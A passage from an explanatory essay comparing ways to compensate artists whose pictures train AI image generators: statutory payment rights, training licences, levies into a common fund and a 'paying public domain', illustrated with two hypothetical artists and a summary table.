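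In the example, either version could supply the same €10 million, so Lotte's and Oskar's payments depend on how the society shares it. French societies already use surveys when full records are unavailable. Devices record the songs played in a sample of 120 nightclubs, and a society uses the results to pay musicians and producers. Suppose that an artists' society with 200,000 members similarly surveys whose pictures appear in books, magazines and websites. The average payment would be €50. If Lotte publishes a fifth as much as the average member and Oskar 100 times as much, she would get €10 and he would get €5,000.

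These payments reflect the success of the artists' own work, regardless of what the generator did with it. That seems reasonable if the money compensates them for competition. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, the legal scholar Josef Drexl thinks that artists whose work never trained an AI system deserve compensation too, because they face the same competition. Artists would then not have to prove that an AI system used their work, and the money would no longer be payment for copying. Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, similarly wants to assess the value of training data for the creative community as a whole instead of asking each artist to prove a claim.

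Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier oppose a statutory right, mainly because they think it would expropriate artists by taking away their power to refuse. They say that legislators have replaced that power with payment only for reasons such as public lending or private copying, and never to help a commercial activity develop. Radio is an awkward counterexample, because EU law lets broadcasters, many of which are businesses, play commercially released recordings without the performers' permission as long as they pay.

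They also say that automatic payment would treat an obscure work like a highly prized one. That would be true if every work earned the same payment, but a collecting society can divide the money by use, as the nightclub survey shows. Their point about who can make the law is stronger. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state could not transfer performers' exclusive rights without their consent unless an EU exception allowed it. France therefore probably couldn't create a statutory right to payment on its own, though the EU could.

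The legal scholar Nicola Lucchi proposed such an EU-wide right in a 2025 study for the European Parliament, which Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier quote. Like the resale royalty, Lucchi's version could not be waived. The Parliament's resolution of March 2026 addressed fair payment, though Open Future says in *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) that it is less decisive than the situation requires.

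Licences and a statutory right could also coexist. Senftleben's *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (2026) discusses how individual and collective payment could be combined, with a basic payment for creators. Under such a system, Oskar could still sell his approval of an imitation, and Lotte would receive some money without having to find a buyer.

### A levy into a common fund

The simplest scheme charges AI companies a tax or levy and spends the money on the arts. French cinema already has a similar support fund, paid for by earmarked taxes. Farchy and Blain leave the idea open for further study. Mistral reportedly favours a tax. That would make sense for an AI company, since a tax is a predictable cost, applies to its competitors too and requires no negotiations with artists.

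If the €10 million paid for 2,000 grants of €5,000 and 40,000 artists applied, Lotte would have a one in twenty chance of a grant. If the fund gave grants according to need, Oskar would get nothing. This is the only scheme in the example that could pay Lotte enough to cover a few months' rent, but she would probably receive nothing, and a committee would decide whether her work deserved support.

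Drexl proposes a different system for journalism, in which voters would choose each year which press publishers receive the proceeds of a citizens' levy, provided the publishers met certain standards. A similar system for artists would probably favour Oskar, because few voters have heard of Lotte.

A levy can also fall on the people who use AI pictures. Under a "paying public domain", anyone can use an unprotected work without permission but has to pay a fee. Victor Hugo argued for one in 1878 to combine free access to dead authors' books with support for literature. Most countries that adopted one have abandoned it. In their 2026 report to the CSPLA, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier consider reviving it for AI outputs, which they regard as being in the public domain.

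They reject the fee as compensation for training. Whether companies may train on protected works, and at what price, is a separate dispute, and they worry that a fee on the resulting pictures would make training look legitimate without settling that dispute. For similar reasons they oppose a plan by the German law professor Matthias Leistner to make providers of AI systems pay a collective fee for drawing ideas, motifs and styles from a shared creative heritage. They object that this would give rights holders a claim on material that copyright does not protect.

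They do see a use for the fee as a way to steer the market. If a company had to pay to publish a synthetic picture, it might hire an illustrator instead or ask a person to shape the output. This purpose determines the other rules:

- The person or organisation that publishes the picture pays, because a charge on the developer would not discourage that choice directly.
- Public use triggers the fee, even without a commercial purpose, so a flyer for a free event would count but a picture on someone's own computer would not.
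- The fee is a flat amount, because many public uses earn nothing that could serve as a base.
- The money goes to a fund for human creation and compensates no one in particular.

To raise €10 million this way, the fund would have to collect €1 on each of ten million published pictures, or one in every hundred that the generator made. Collecting it from millions of publishers would be much harder than charging a few developers. A levy on developers would still discourage synthetic pictures a little, because developers would pass most of it on to users. But private users would pay too, which Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier want to avoid.

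They concede that the scheme is largely unworkable for now, because nobody has to disclose that a picture is AI-generated. Some people would hide it, and others would wrongly believe that their few instructions had made them authors. Even specialists find it hard to say when instructions amount to authorship. Origin labels would make it harder to hide the use of AI, but they wouldn't settle that question.

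Businesses have a financial incentive to use unprotected material. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier heard that some French venues already refuse to pay the fee for playing recorded music, saying they play only synthetic tracks. A flat charge on those tracks would reduce the saving. Without one, payments to human musicians could shrink even if no court finds that an AI company infringed their rights.

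### What each scheme has to record

The same €10 million reaches Lotte and Oskar very differently:

| Scheme | Who pays, and on what | How artists share the money | Lotte | Oskar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per output | The company running the generator, on each picture | Measured influence | €5 or less | €20,000 |
| Training licence | The developer, under a contract | Number of works | €5 | €50, or a separate deal |
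| Statutory right | The developer, or the company selling the system | Survey of published work | €10 | €5,000 |
| Levy into a fund | AI companies, on revenue | Grants | €5,000 or, more often, nothing | Nothing |

The results depend on the invented figures, particularly the 40 per cent credit for Oskar and the size of the society. If twice as many artists joined the society, the average payment would halve. But Lotte's training royalty would be small even with different figures, because she supplied one picture in every two million.

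Only payment per output needs output attribution. A training licence needs a list of works and their owners. Photo agencies already have one, but companies that collect pictures from the web usually don't. Such a list is enough to pay people by the number of works they supplied, but it doesn't show how much each work contributed to an output. Farchy and Blain compare it to the ingredients in a kitchen cupboard, from which you can't tell how much of each went into a dish.

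A statutory right to payment that uses a survey doesn't require a list of training works, so a developer that kept no records would owe the same as one that did. Payments would be easier to collect, but developers would lose one reason to keep records that artists could use for other claims. A levy on revenue requires only the company's accounts.

The survey and the fund would still miss artists unknown to the institutions that pay. Many of the two million artists are amateurs who posted pictures under a nickname and have never heard of a collecting society. A society could hold their money for some years, as societies do with unclaimed royalties, and then divide it among its members. If Lotte had joined, she would gain at the expense of people whose pictures had trained the generator just as much as hers.
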